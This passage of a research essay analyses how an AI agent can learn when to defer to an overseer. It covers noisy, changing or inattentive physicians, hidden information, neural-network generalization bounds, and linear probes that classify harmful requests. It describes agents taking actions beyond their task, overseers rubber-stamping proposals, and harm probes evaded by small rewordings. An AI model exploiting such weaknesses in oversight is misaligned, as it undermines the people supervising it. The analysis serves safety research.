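The contrast between words and shapes matters most for the agent. The students could invent many more rules for words because they already knew so much about them. A physician knows patients far better than the students knew the shapes, so she could probably apply a rich set of rules to patients. Zhu and colleagues also suspect that complexity depends on what people already know. But their method measures the rules people can come up with, and a physician may use only a small part of these at work.

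### Short rules are easier to learn

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, provides some evidence on which rules people prefer. He measured a rule by the length of its shortest logical formula, which is the number of times the formula mentions a feature. Among rules about three yes/no features, "the first feature is present" has length 1, "the first two are both present or both absent" has length 4, and "an even number of the three are present" has length 10.

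Feldman tested 41 types of rule, far more than anyone before him. His 215 subjects looked at drawings of amoebas that differed in up to four features, such as the size and shading of the nuclei. They saw all the members and non-members of an invented species for 10 to 20 seconds and then classified each drawing from memory. People made more errors when the shortest formula for the rule was longer, and fewer when the species had fewer members than non-members. Together, the two effects explained about half of the variation in difficulty.

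A physician who learned her rules from experience probably learned short ones more easily, which supports designers who give short rules more prior weight. If her rule on 20 yes/no features has a formula of length six or less, it belongs to a class with VC dimension at most 42, compared with 1,048,576 for the class of all rules on those features.

The experiment's conditions were very different from a hospital's, though. Feldman could not explain half of the variation, which was concentrated partly in the rules with four features, and a patient's record has hundreds. Long rules were harder to learn in 20 seconds, but physicians train for years. Feldman also mentions a popular theory that people learn a simple main rule and memorize the exceptions. On that theory, the complexity of a physician's judgement depends on how many exceptions she has memorized.

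### Simple rules for bail and traffic fines

Records of professional decisions avoid some of these problems, because they come from people doing their real jobs. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) compared two models of bail decisions in two courts: one that weighed all the relevant information, as due process requires, and the *matching heuristic*, which looked at a few cues in turn. The heuristic predicted the decisions better in both courts. The judges mainly followed what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, and those earlier decisions had no significant relation to the facts of the case.

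Under this heuristic, the judge checks cues in order and denies bail at the first warning sign, such as a request from the prosecution. If there is none among the first few cues, the judge grants bail. Since every warning sign leads to the same decision, the order affects only how soon the judge stops looking. The rule is therefore equivalent to the physician's checklist, on which a patient must pass every item. Its VC dimension and Littlestone dimension both equal the number of possible cues.

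Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, could not reproduce Dhami's finding in other courts that the heuristic beat a weighted sum. They used 639 case files from two traffic judges in an Israeli city and coded eleven features of each case, including the seriousness of the offence, the driver's age and whether a lawyer was present. They fitted each model to some of the files and tested it on others. They also recount a criticism that earlier work by Dhami and a colleague had given the heuristic an extra adjustable number.

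Whether judges weigh the evidence or go down a checklist and stop at the first warning sign matters a great deal to a psychologist, but much less to an agent that has to learn the rule. With eleven yes/no features, the checklist has a VC dimension of 11 and the weighted sum has one of at most 12. Defendants may also use simple rules. In *How do defendants choose their trial court?*, 255 offenders chose between a lower court, which convicts more often, and a higher court, which can impose longer sentences. A lexicographic model predicted their choices better than a utility-maximizing model did.

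These studies suggest that a rule of low dimension can predict much of what professionals decide in routine cases, but they don't show that the professionals' own rules come from a class of low dimension. If a checklist predicts 90% of a physician's decisions, she may be using the checklist and making mistakes in the other 10%, or she may be using it with a long list of exceptions. The records fit both explanations. The class of checklists has a dimension of about a dozen, while the class of checklists with exceptions has a dimension at least as large as the number of exceptions it allows.

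Some of the mismatch between checklists and human judgements is surely noise. Magistrates who unknowingly judged the same bail case twice often disagreed with themselves, with an agreement score of 0.60 to 0.69 out of 1, according to *A Multi-disciplinary and Comparative Approach to Evaluating Pre-trial Detention Decisions*. But even if a checklist had matched all 639 traffic sentences, the most we could say with 95% confidence is that it would be wrong in less than 0.47% of similar cases. That would allow up to 4,700 errors in a million cases, and those errors might include every dangerous case.

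Studies of this kind also tend to remove exceptions before the analysis. Leiser and Schatzberg left out many features because these applied to too few cases for meaningful analysis. They then combined each judge's fines, suspensions and prison terms into a single score and split it into "punitive" and "nonpunitive". This is sensible for studying how judges usually decide, but a rare feature that completely changes a sentence would be missing from the data.

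An agent that relies on such a model also misses whatever the model leaves out. *Active learning with human heuristics* (2024) proposes that learners treat the people who label their examples as users of fast-and-frugal heuristics, partly because these heuristics lead to systematic mistakes that a learner can allow for. That helps if people do use them, but if the physician looks at a cue that isn't in the model, the agent will mistake her correct answers for errors.

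### The vehicle in the park

Legal philosophers have thought about exceptions for much longer than computer scientists have. The most famous example comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart described such rules as having an *open texture*, meaning that they have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. The lawmakers did not foresee the doubtful cases and had no settled purpose about them, so somebody has to decide them when they come up.

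Open texture is a problem for the agent because the physician may not have a rule yet. Until she meets a patient with an unfamiliar combination of illnesses, nothing in her mind determines which dose she would choose. Her policy can still be defined as whatever she would say if asked, but designers then have little basis for specifying a small class of policies that contains it.

Hart's picture allows a partial answer, in which the agent decides the core cases itself and asks about the fringe. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does something like this when it asks about every unfamiliar patient. This works if doubtful cases look unfamiliar, but in 1958 the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart with a doubtful case that looks familiar. Local patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, so an agent judging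 by physical resemblance would treat it as a core case, even though it is doubtful that the rule forbids it.

The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy and other *particularists* hold that any feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, depending on the other features of the case. Taken literally, this would make moral judgements as hard to predict from past examples as coin flips.

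Few people judge as freely as particularism allows, and a physician who did could not teach students. Experiments with short formulas point the same way. Subjects had the most trouble with the rule that depends on whether an even number of features is present, the one in its family where each feature's effect depends on all the others. Safety is compatible with particularism being true in some cases, but the agent must know which cases those are.

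A single exception in the records is hard to interpret. If the physician once gave an unexpected dose, she may have made a mistake, or the patient may have belonged to a rare type for which she would always choose that dose. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) shows that no learner can tell an outlier from an atypical case from one appearance. A general bound on the learner's errors doesn't separate the two either, because it has to hold even if every case seen once is an outlier. A learner that decides how many such cases to memorize by minimizing the bound will therefore memorize none of them.

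Structural risk minimization, which also picks the policy with the lowest bound, likewise tends to treat a rare exception as noise unless it recurs often enough to justify the extra complexity. This helps keep the average error low, but if the exception is an allergy, ignoring it could kill the next patient who has it.

### Complex values and simple dangers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, has made the most sweeping argument against simplicity. He holds that human values have no short description, because people care about many separate things, such as friendship, novelty, fairness and freedom from pain, and no formula generates the whole list. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), he imagines a machine that can bring about any outcome its user specifies. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks it to get her as far from the building as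 possible, and the building explodes and throws her out. Each repair to the wish leaves another loophole. Yudkowsky concludes that a machine can grant wishes safely only if it shares all the standards its user would apply to the result.

"Value is Fragile" (2009) adds that getting most of the list of human values right may not help. A machine that had every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one excellent experience.

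If he is right, a class of short rules won't contain the rule of an overseer who judges by all her values. A rule with a long description can still be learnable, since the agent may already know most of it, for example from a copy of the hospital's protocol. But somebody has to supply the missing parts, and each yes/no answer from the overseer provides at most one bit. An agent that lacked a million independent bits of her values would need at least a million answers to recover them all.

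The argument applies fully only to a machine that searches all possible outcomes for the best one, because a search that broad finds loopholes. An agent that chooses between two doses has fewer ways to follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, and it does not need to know why the physician prefers one dose.

Others reply that it is easier to recognize danger than to specify value. People who disagree about what makes a life good agree that poisoning a patient is bad. Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that harmful side effects may be more alike across tasks than the tasks themselves. A cleaning robot and a painting robot have different goals, but neither should knock over the furniture. An agent might then learn about harm in one task and reuse that knowledge in others.

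The reply requires only a simple category that contains all the dangerous cases, even if danger itself is not simple, because the agent can ask about everything in that category. In the earlier example of drug pairs, naming such a category took far fewer bits than listing the dangerous pairs, though it led to some needless questions. The same approach does not help a machine that must find the best outcome by human values, because the machine would still have to pick that outcome from a category that also contains many bad ones.

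This seems right, and it is the best reason to hope that an agent can learn when to defer even if it can't learn everything its overseer cares about. But it depends on there being a safe action. In the drug pair example, refusing a pair is harmless, so only approving one can be dangerous. In the dosing problem, either dose can kill the wrong patient. The agent must know which dose each patient needs to know which cases are dangerous, so recognizing danger is exactly as hard as doing the physician's job.

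A simple category can also be too large to be useful. Almost any drug can kill someone, and if the only short description that covers all the dangerous prescriptions is "prescriptions for patients over 60", the agent may have to ask about half of the hospital's prescriptions. It could learn to ask less often by finding patterns within the category, but only if those patterns are simple.

Recognizing a harmful outcome is also often simpler than recognizing an action that will lead to it. Anyone can see that a patient's death is a catastrophe, but whether a given dose will kill depends on the patient's kidneys, genes and other drugs, so a rule for judging doses is as complicated as the medicine. The agent could learn the medicine from patient records and ask people only which outcomes count as catastrophes, in which case the simplicity of these judgements would help. But the overseer in the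 theorems answers questions about actions, so her rule has to cover both which outcomes are catastrophes and which actions lead to them.

Finally, people do not always recognize danger. Doctors routinely X-rayed pregnant women, and many continued for years after Alice Stewart and her colleagues linked the practice to childhood cancer in the 1950s. The doctors' rule was simple, and an agent could have learned it from a modest number of answers. The agent would have had almost no regret relative to the doctors, because it would have harmed the same children.

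## Overseers who are inconsistent, who change, or who know more than the agent sees

The guarantees for an agent that asks for help assume that the physician settled on her policy before the first patient arrived, that she always gives the same dose in the same case, and that the agent sees everything she takes into account. Plaut and colleagues call full observability and a known policy class standard but limiting assumptions. Real physicians are sometimes inconsistent, change their practice when they read new research, and notice things that nobody enters in the record.

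### When no policy fits

Suppose the policy class has Littlestone dimension 10 and the agent learns the physician's answer after each of a million cases. If some policy in the class fits all her answers, the agent makes at most 10 mistakes. If none does, one can limit only the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best policy in the class. For T cases and dimension d, Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2009 that the lowest number of extra mistakes an agent can guarantee is between √(dT/8) and √(½ dT ln T). Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, removed the logarithm from the upper bound, so the number is on the order of √(dT), or about 3,200 in this example. *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) gives the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, for more than two actions.

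The lower bound uses a physician who follows no rule and chooses each dose by flipping a fair coin. The adversary takes ten cases from a mistake tree and presents each one 100,000 times in a row. Since no agent can predict the flips, any agent is wrong half the time on average. In each block, though, one dose happens to come up somewhat more often than the other, and a policy that prescribes it makes about 110 fewer mistakes than the agent. Because the class shatters the tree, it contains a policy that prescribes the more frequent dose in all ten blocks and so makes about 1,100 fewer mistakes in total.

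Extra mistakes are rarer when some policy nearly matches the physician's decisions. If the best policy disagrees with the physician in 1,000 of the million cases, another bound by Ben-David and colleagues allows about 660 extra mistakes.

Plaut and colleagues note that rates of order √T are not good enough for their last reduction, which extends the safety guarantee to environments where actions change later cases. The gap between the two rates matters more when the agent asks only occasionally. If the agent gets answers for 32,000 of the million patients, Littlestone's learner makes at most about 310 mistakes over the whole run, but a learner with √(dT) extra mistakes may make about 18,000.

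The count of extra mistakes also excludes those the best policy makes. If the best cut-off disagrees with the physician about 1% of patients, even an agent that finds it immediately will disagree with her 10,000 times in a million cases. A disagreement may be harmless if the physician made a mistake, but it could be lethal if she was right to make an exception.

### Random slips

Much better rates are possible if the physician has a rule and only sometimes fails to follow it. In a noise model that Ben-David and colleagues analyse, some policy in the class describes what she means to do. In each case she departs from it with probability at most γ, independently of her other answers. If γ is below one half, the agent is expected to depart from her intended policy at most

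d ln T / (1 − 2√(γ(1−γ)))

times. The table applies this to a million cases and d = 10.

| Slip rate γ | Physician's slips | Agent's mistakes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 172 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 345 |
| 25% | 250,000 | 1,031 |
| 40% | 400,000 | 6,838 |
| 49% | 490,000 | about 690,000 |

An agent combines the physician's answers about many patients, so independent mistakes in applying her rule tend to cancel out. The agent can therefore follow the rule far more faithfully than she does, unless she is close to guessing.

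Even a physician who rarely makes mistakes can make the agent unsafe, because the agent also relies on stored answers about similar patients. If the physician once accidentally gave the full dose to a patient who scored 20, the agent will treat that answer as evidence that the full dose is safe for scores near 20. Designers could require three matching answers from nearby patients instead of one. At a slip rate of 10%, all three answers would be slips only one time in a thousand, but the agent would have to ask about more patients before it could treat a new one as familiar.

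The agent could also ask the same question several times and follow the majority. If the overseer errs independently 10% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong about 0.9% of the time, and the majority of 25 is wrong less than twice in ten million. To be 99% sure that 32,000 answers are all correct, the agent would have to ask each question about 25 times. That is 800,000 questions for a million patients, while the learner in the table doesn't need to repeat any.

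Asking the physician the same question repeatedly doesn't help if she remembers her first answer and sticks to it. It is also slow in close cases: if she gives the wrong dose 49% of the time, the agent needs nearly 7,000 answers about one patient to be 95% sure which dose she favours. If she decides by a cut-off on a single score, these cases lie next to the cut-off, where local generalization makes a mistake nearly harmless. But when several considerations conflict, a choice that is close for the physician may still determine whether the patient lives or dies.

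### How often people contradict themselves

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. It analysed 404 participants who completed at least three of five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, including the same six shown twice every time. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used a similar design with fewer participants and up to ten sessions. On average, participants in the 2025 study changed their answer to the same comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had some advantage over the other. An agent could cope with slips at these rates if they were independent. The participants were laypeople judging invented cases, so the rates for physicians may differ.

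*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* found that examiners mostly repeated their earlier decisions about the same prints. Most of the inconsistency was over whether a print contained enough information for a conclusion, and the examiners' own ratings of difficulty predicted which decisions would be inconsistent. An agent could ask the physician how hard she finds each case and rely less on her answers in the hard ones.

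People who supervise AI agents seem less consistent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people oversaw 18 scripted actions by an assistant that handled emails and a trip to the airport. They first said which kinds of action the assistant should take automatically, ask about, or never take. Their later decisions about what to allow matched these preferences only about three quarters of the time, although the whole session took about 11 minutes. No real money or data was at stake, which may have made them careless.

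A language model that replaces the human overseer can also be inconsistent. On one benchmark in *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most reliable model gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Researchers rarely check whether annotators give the same labels when they judge the same items again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported this.

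### When experts disagree with one another

A hospital may have several physicians on call. An agent that treats their answers as one person's will mistake their disagreements for slips.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales. Although the psychiatrists first practised together for 90 minutes, the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts.

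The psychiatrists disagreed in a consistent way. One gave 92% of the responses a 2 for how clearly they stated the chatbot's limits, and gave high marks only for an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI. Another was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the second gave a 4. Either standard looks simple enough for an agent to learn, but averaging the two produces a standard that neither psychiatrist holds, and more ratings from the same people would not change that.

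One remedy is to add the physician's identity to the description of each case, so that the agent learns a separate rule for each physician. The agent then needs more answers, and the hospital still has to decide whose rule to follow.

Agreement depends heavily on what people are judging. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters assessed 449 days of chatbot behaviour. Their agreement, measured by the same correlation, was 0.82 on the stage at which the chatbot recognised the problem but 0.51 on how it interpreted the user's experiences. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labelled 198 outputs of agents that operate phones. Their kappa, a score on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.85.

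Cases near a rule's boundary are harder to judge. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten annotators judged each response against a safety rule, and individual judgements matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time on responses written to be close to the rule's boundary. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that AI annotators also disagree, with any two of them giving conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples.

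Disagreements are often a matter of degree. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, a second examiner reached the same conclusion as the first 40.4% of the time, but directly contradicted it only 1.2% of the time. If physicians also differ mainly in how confident they are, an agent that needs only a yes or no could still learn from all of them.

### A rule that changes

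Occasional changes in the physician's cut-off are not hard to learn in principle. Suppose she changes it at most five times in a million cases, and the score takes whole numbers from 0 to 100. One can treat each possible history of cut-offs as a single policy that also takes the case number as an input. There are about 10⁴⁰ such histories, so by the counting bound an agent that sees every answer makes at most 132 mistakes, compared with 6 for a cut-off that never changes.

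The weighted vote that Plaut and colleagues use would work badly with an overseer who changes her rule, because it counts disagreements over the whole run. Suppose the physician uses a cut-off of 50 for the first 500,000 patients, then reads new research and raises it to 55, and 5% of patients score between the two. The old cut-off fits the record better until she has used the new one for another 500,000 patients. Until then, the agent gives about 25,000 patients a full dose that she would no longer give. It rarely asks about them, because her old answers make them look familiar. If the risk of a wrong dose rises by 0.001 per point, as in the running example, this could cause about 60 catastrophes.

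When the law changes on a known date, the designers can discard the answers it affects. Gradual changes are harder to handle. An agent that relies mainly on recent answers adapts faster, but it has fewer answers for averaging out slips. If the physician's rule keeps changing at a steady rate, the agent has to keep asking, and the share of cases in which it asks cannot fall to zero.

Keswani and colleagues found signs of both slips and real change. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely more on the feature they cared about most. They may have worked out what they thought, in which case the agent should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot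 tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

### Answers that depend on the agent

When no policy is assumed to fit all of the physician's answers, the guarantees hold only if those answers don't depend on the agent's predictions. Ben-David and colleagues cite Thomas Cover's 1965 observation that learning otherwise fails even with two policies. If the policies are "always full" and "always reduced", and the physician always names the dose that the agent did not propose, the agent is wrong every time. The better of the two policies is wrong at most half the time, so over T rounds the agent makes at least T/2 more mistakes than that policy.

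Few physicians are so contrary, and a more realistic worry is that the physician agrees too easily. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people which personal data an assistant could share to complete various tasks. Some requests included data the task did not need. Participants shared such data 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary and about 38% of the time when they saw that it was not.

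The way the agent asks for permission also seems to matter. In the study with 18 scripted actions, seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven. Others first set general rules, most of which required the assistant to ask. In this group, 60% of the same actions went ahead, counting those the rules allowed or blocked automatically.

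Suppose the physician accepts the agent's proposal without thinking 60% of the time, and otherwise gives her own view. When the agent proposes the wrong dose, most of her answers will confirm it. The slip rate in these cases is above one half, so the noise guarantee no longer applies, and asking again only makes the agent more confident in its mistake. The agent can reduce this problem by asking for her decision before showing her its proposal, which is also how queries work in the theorems.

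The physician's attention can also vary. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that software practitioners monitor an agent more or less closely depending on how much they trust it and how tired they are. If the agent's good record makes the physician less attentive, her answers may become less reliable just as the agent starts to ask less often.

Still, people's answers are partly predictable. Wu and colleagues built a system that predicted permission choices with 85.1% accuracy, and with 94.4% accuracy when it was confident. For entertainment and for smart-home tasks, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything. Only 32% to 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel, so people's rules were less uniform where mistakes can be costly.

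### What the agent cannot see

Suppose the physician gives the full dose to patients who score 50 or above, unless they take a second drug that also strains the kidneys. The agent sees the scores but not which other drugs the patients take.

| Patient | Score | Second drug (hidden from the agent) | Physician's dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | no | full |
| B | 72 | yes | reduced |
| C | 85 | yes | reduced |
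| D | 64 | no | full |

If 30% of patients take the second drug, the agent sees her choose the reduced dose for about 30% of patients at every score from 50 upwards, with no pattern it can detect. This looks to the agent like a physician who uses a cut-off of 50 but often slips. Since 30% is below one half, a learner built for random slips will soon settle on that cut-off and give the full dose to everyone who scores 50 or more. If 600,000 of a million patients score at least 50, about 180,000 will get a full dose that she would have withheld, and none of these doses count as mistakes under the noise guarantee.

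Local generalization also fails here. Patients A and B look identical to the agent, so the distance between them is zero, but the dose that is safe for A may kill B.

Asking the physician twice about the same patient helps to tell hidden information from slips. If she always gives patient A the full dose and patient B the reduced dose, she is probably using something missing from the record. But she might just be remembering her earlier answers, so it is better to wait some time before asking again.

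Once the agent can see the second drug, the problem is easy, because the class of cut-off rules with or without this exception has VC dimension 2. If the agent can't see it, it has to keep asking about everyone who scores 50 or above, and the share of cases in which it asks never falls to zero. Designers could add every detail that might matter, but each adds a feature, and the number of features appears in the exponent of the safety bounds.

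The overseer may also lack information. One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues pointed out that a response's risk depends on how isolated the user is and whom they might consult, neither of which the raters could see.

### A physician who is consistently wrong

A mistaken physician can satisfy every assumption. Suppose the medically correct cut-off is 50, but she has always used 40. Her policy is fixed and belongs to the class, so the agent learns it quickly and has regret close to zero, while giving the full dose to patients who score between 40 and 49, as she does.

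An agent can thus become more reliable than a physician who slips at random, but it will reproduce a consistent error. Kosoy's agent can do better than a suboptimal advisor, because it also learns from rewards and the advisor sometimes takes the best action. Some variation in the advisor's behaviour helps this agent by showing it other safe actions. The physician who always gives the full dose at 45 doesn't show the agent any other safe action for that case.

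Checks for consistency would not reveal her error either, because she would give the same answers a year later, and colleagues who trained with her might agree with all of them. Somebody has to look at what happened to the patients to discover that the cut-off should be 50.

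## Neural networks and learned representations

Cut-offs and checklists are easy to describe, but most agents now in use are large neural networks. A network's policy class contains every rule it can compute with some setting of its weights, and this class is enormous.

### The dimension of a billion weights

In a ReLU network, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network with W weights and L layers lies between

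c W L log(W/L) and C W L log W,

where c and C are constants.

The lower bound comes from a network that stores answers in the digits of its weights. The binary weight 0.1011, for example, can hold the doses of four patients, with 1 for the full dose and 0 for the reduced one. The first layer selects the weight for a group of patients, and later layers read the digit for one of them. Extra layers can read more digits, so the dimension grows with depth as well as with the number of weights.

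With a billion weights and 28 layers, this construction shatters about 60 billion cases, but it needs 60 bits per weight. Many networks store only 16 bits per weight, and the counting bound limits the dimension of any network with a billion such weights to 16 billion. Even then, Pabbaraju's bound requires about 15 trillion answers to keep the error rate below 1%, which would take a physician almost half a million years at one answer per second.

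### Networks that fit noise

Real networks learn from far fewer examples than this. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) is the best-known demonstration that VC dimension does not explain why. The experimenters took a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks, and replaced the labels with random ones. With the training settings unchanged, the networks learned the random labels perfectly but misclassified 90% of new images, which is no better than guessing. The same kinds of network classified new images well when trained on the true labels.

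The networks memorized tens of thousands of images, whereas the students in Zhu and colleagues' similar test could not manage 40 shapes.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the random-label experiment is evidence against the suggestion that training can reach only a small, simple part of the policy class. If the rules within reach formed a simple class, none of them could have matched the random labels, and the networks would have made many errors in training. When the experimenters also switched off the usual methods for discouraging complexity, the networks did only slightly worse on new images.

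Mikhail Belkin and co-authors later found that as they enlarged a network, its error on new cases first fell, then rose until the network was just big enough to fit all its training data, and then fell again. Designers who kept the class small, as the classical theory recommends, would have stopped enlarging the network before the second fall.

### Margins and compression

Some newer bounds ignore the number of weights and look at the trained network instead. One uses the *margin*, which is how clearly the network prefers the right answer to the next best. As *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) states this 2017 result, the error rate on new cases exceeds the share of training cases with a margin below γ by at most about

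(s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) / (γ√m),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of training cases and each s is the most that one layer can stretch its input.

The product weakens the bound. If each of 30 layers can double its input, the product is about a billion, and with γ = 1 the bound is uninformative until m reaches about 10¹⁸. Most bounds of this type still depend on such a product, according to *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026). According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), these bounds can also get worse as the network's actual performance improves.

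Compression has worked better. If someone can describe a network in b bits, it belongs to a class of limited size, and with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on n training cases by at most

√[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

A network with a billion weights stored at 4 bits each has b = 4 billion, so the bound stays above 100% until n exceeds about 1.4 billion. If the same network could be compressed to a million bits, 1.4 billion cases would limit the excess to 1.6%.

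The first informative bounds of this family came in 2017 and covered a small network that read handwritten digits. By 2024 there were bounds for language models too, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). The best so far come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. They train a "student" model on samples of its own text, which a "teacher" model selects. Anyone who has the list of selections can rebuild the student, and the list is short because the two models mostly agree. The list takes roughly one bit per weight, and less per weight as models grow, so the guarantee is tighter for larger models.

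A different approach is to count a model's active learned features instead of its weights. For a model with two billion weights, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) guarantees a loss of at most 13.6 bits per token (a word or part of one). This bound is barely informative, since random guessing gives a loss of 18 bits.

Researchers disagree about how much these bounds explain. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that they explain why very large networks succeed, because training favours simple solutions among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that compression bounds are tight only if models with short descriptions happen to fit the data, and that no theorem shows they will.

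The objection matters to designers because they can use VC dimension to work out before training how many answers will be enough, but can calculate a compression bound only after training. The compression bound also limits only the average error, and only on data like the training data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that the bound may hold only for the compressed network, not the original.

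### A simple rule on learned features

An agent can use what it has already learned to learn the physician's rule. Suppose she refuses penicillin to anyone whose notes mention an allergy to it. This rule is very complicated when written in terms of the letters on the page, because it has to cover "came out in hives after amoxicillin" but not "no known allergies". A language model that has read a lot of medical text may already represent the allergy as a feature, in which case the rule is a threshold on one number, the feature's value.

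Designers can keep such a model fixed and learn only a weighted sum of its features. Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, represents text with 4,096 numbers at each layer. A linear rule on these numbers has VC dimension 4,097, no matter how many weights produced them. Pabbaraju's bound is then about 4 million answers instead of trillions. This works only if the features are fixed before the physician starts answering, because if her answers also change the model's weights, the policy class is again the whole network.

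Researchers call such a linear rule a *probe*, and they usually train it on a few hundred examples. With 450 examples and 4,096 features, a linear rule can typically match any labels, so VC dimension doesn't guarantee that these probes will work on new examples, and researchers have to test that by experiment.

### Are judgements of harm linear?

In *False Sense of Security* by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), probes separated harmful from harmless requests with more than 98% accuracy when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests. On other datasets, the same probes detected at most 43% of harmful requests, and in one case none.

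The probes had mostly learned how harmful requests are phrased. When the experimenters made harmful requests harmless with small edits, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. That rose to 83% to 100% after a paraphrase removed the telltale phrasing. A simple classifier that counted words did almost as well as the probes on the original data.

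This is strong evidence against those probes, but a linear rule for harm could still exist. Many linear rules fitted the training data, which gave no basis for choosing one that tracks harm over those that track wording.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on paired requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so that alarming words appeared in both safe and unsafe requests. Tsatsos measured the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe request above a random safe one. On kinds of request left out of training, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on this measure. On requests from other sources, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

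The probes also kept working after developers trained the models further, although the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. An agent might therefore not have to relearn its overseer's rule after every update.

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), probes for separate kinds of harm pointed in such similar directions that a few dimensions captured most of them. If that result holds, the effective dimension could be far below 4,097. But the combined probe performed unevenly on new data, and for one of the two models it labelled many harmful requests as safe.

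Harm thus seems to be partly linear in these models' features, at least when deciding whether a chatbot should refuse a request. These datasets contain no decisions like a physician's choice of dose, which requires finer judgement.

### Many features still have to be covered

Learned features lower d but do not reduce n, the number of features, which appears in the exponent of the safety bounds. With n = 4,096, the agent makes T^(8193/8194) learning queries over T cases, which is 99.8% of the cases when T is a million. The share falls to half only when T is about 10²⁴⁶⁷.

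If just three directions mattered, the share would be 18%. The agent would then measure similarity along those three alone, and local generalization would have to hold there. The harmless requests that the probes flagged show that different cases can end up close together. That confusion only causes needless queries. A dangerous case that landed among harmless ones would be worse, because the agent would treat it as familiar and not ask.

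### Learning with a simulator

Real cases come from some process rather than an adversary, and designers can sometimes simulate that process. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning with Simulators* that finite VC dimension is enough for learning when such a simulator is available, even if each case depends on all the earlier ones.

In their model, nature draws a whole sequence of T patients, and the agent can draw N complete sequences of its own from a simulator. The physician's policy belongs to a class of VC dimension d and is fixed before the draw. The agent predicts her answer for each patient and then sees it. Its expected number of mistakes is at most of the order of

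d log T + dT/N + K (d + T/log(1 + N/T)),

where K measures in bits how far the simulator's distribution of sequences is from the real one.

With a perfect simulator, K is zero. For cut-offs with a million patients and a million simulated runs, this comes to about 21 mistakes, even though the Littlestone dimension is infinite. If the real patients got closer and closer to the physician's cut-off, as in the adversary's binary search, the simulated ones would too, which would reveal the cut-off. The theorem does not require smooth inputs either.

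Imperfect simulators are much less useful. K adds up over the whole sequence, and even if it totals only 1 bit for a million patients, a billion simulated runs still leave a term of about 100,000 mistakes. Voitovych and colleagues show that this trade-off is essentially unavoidable.

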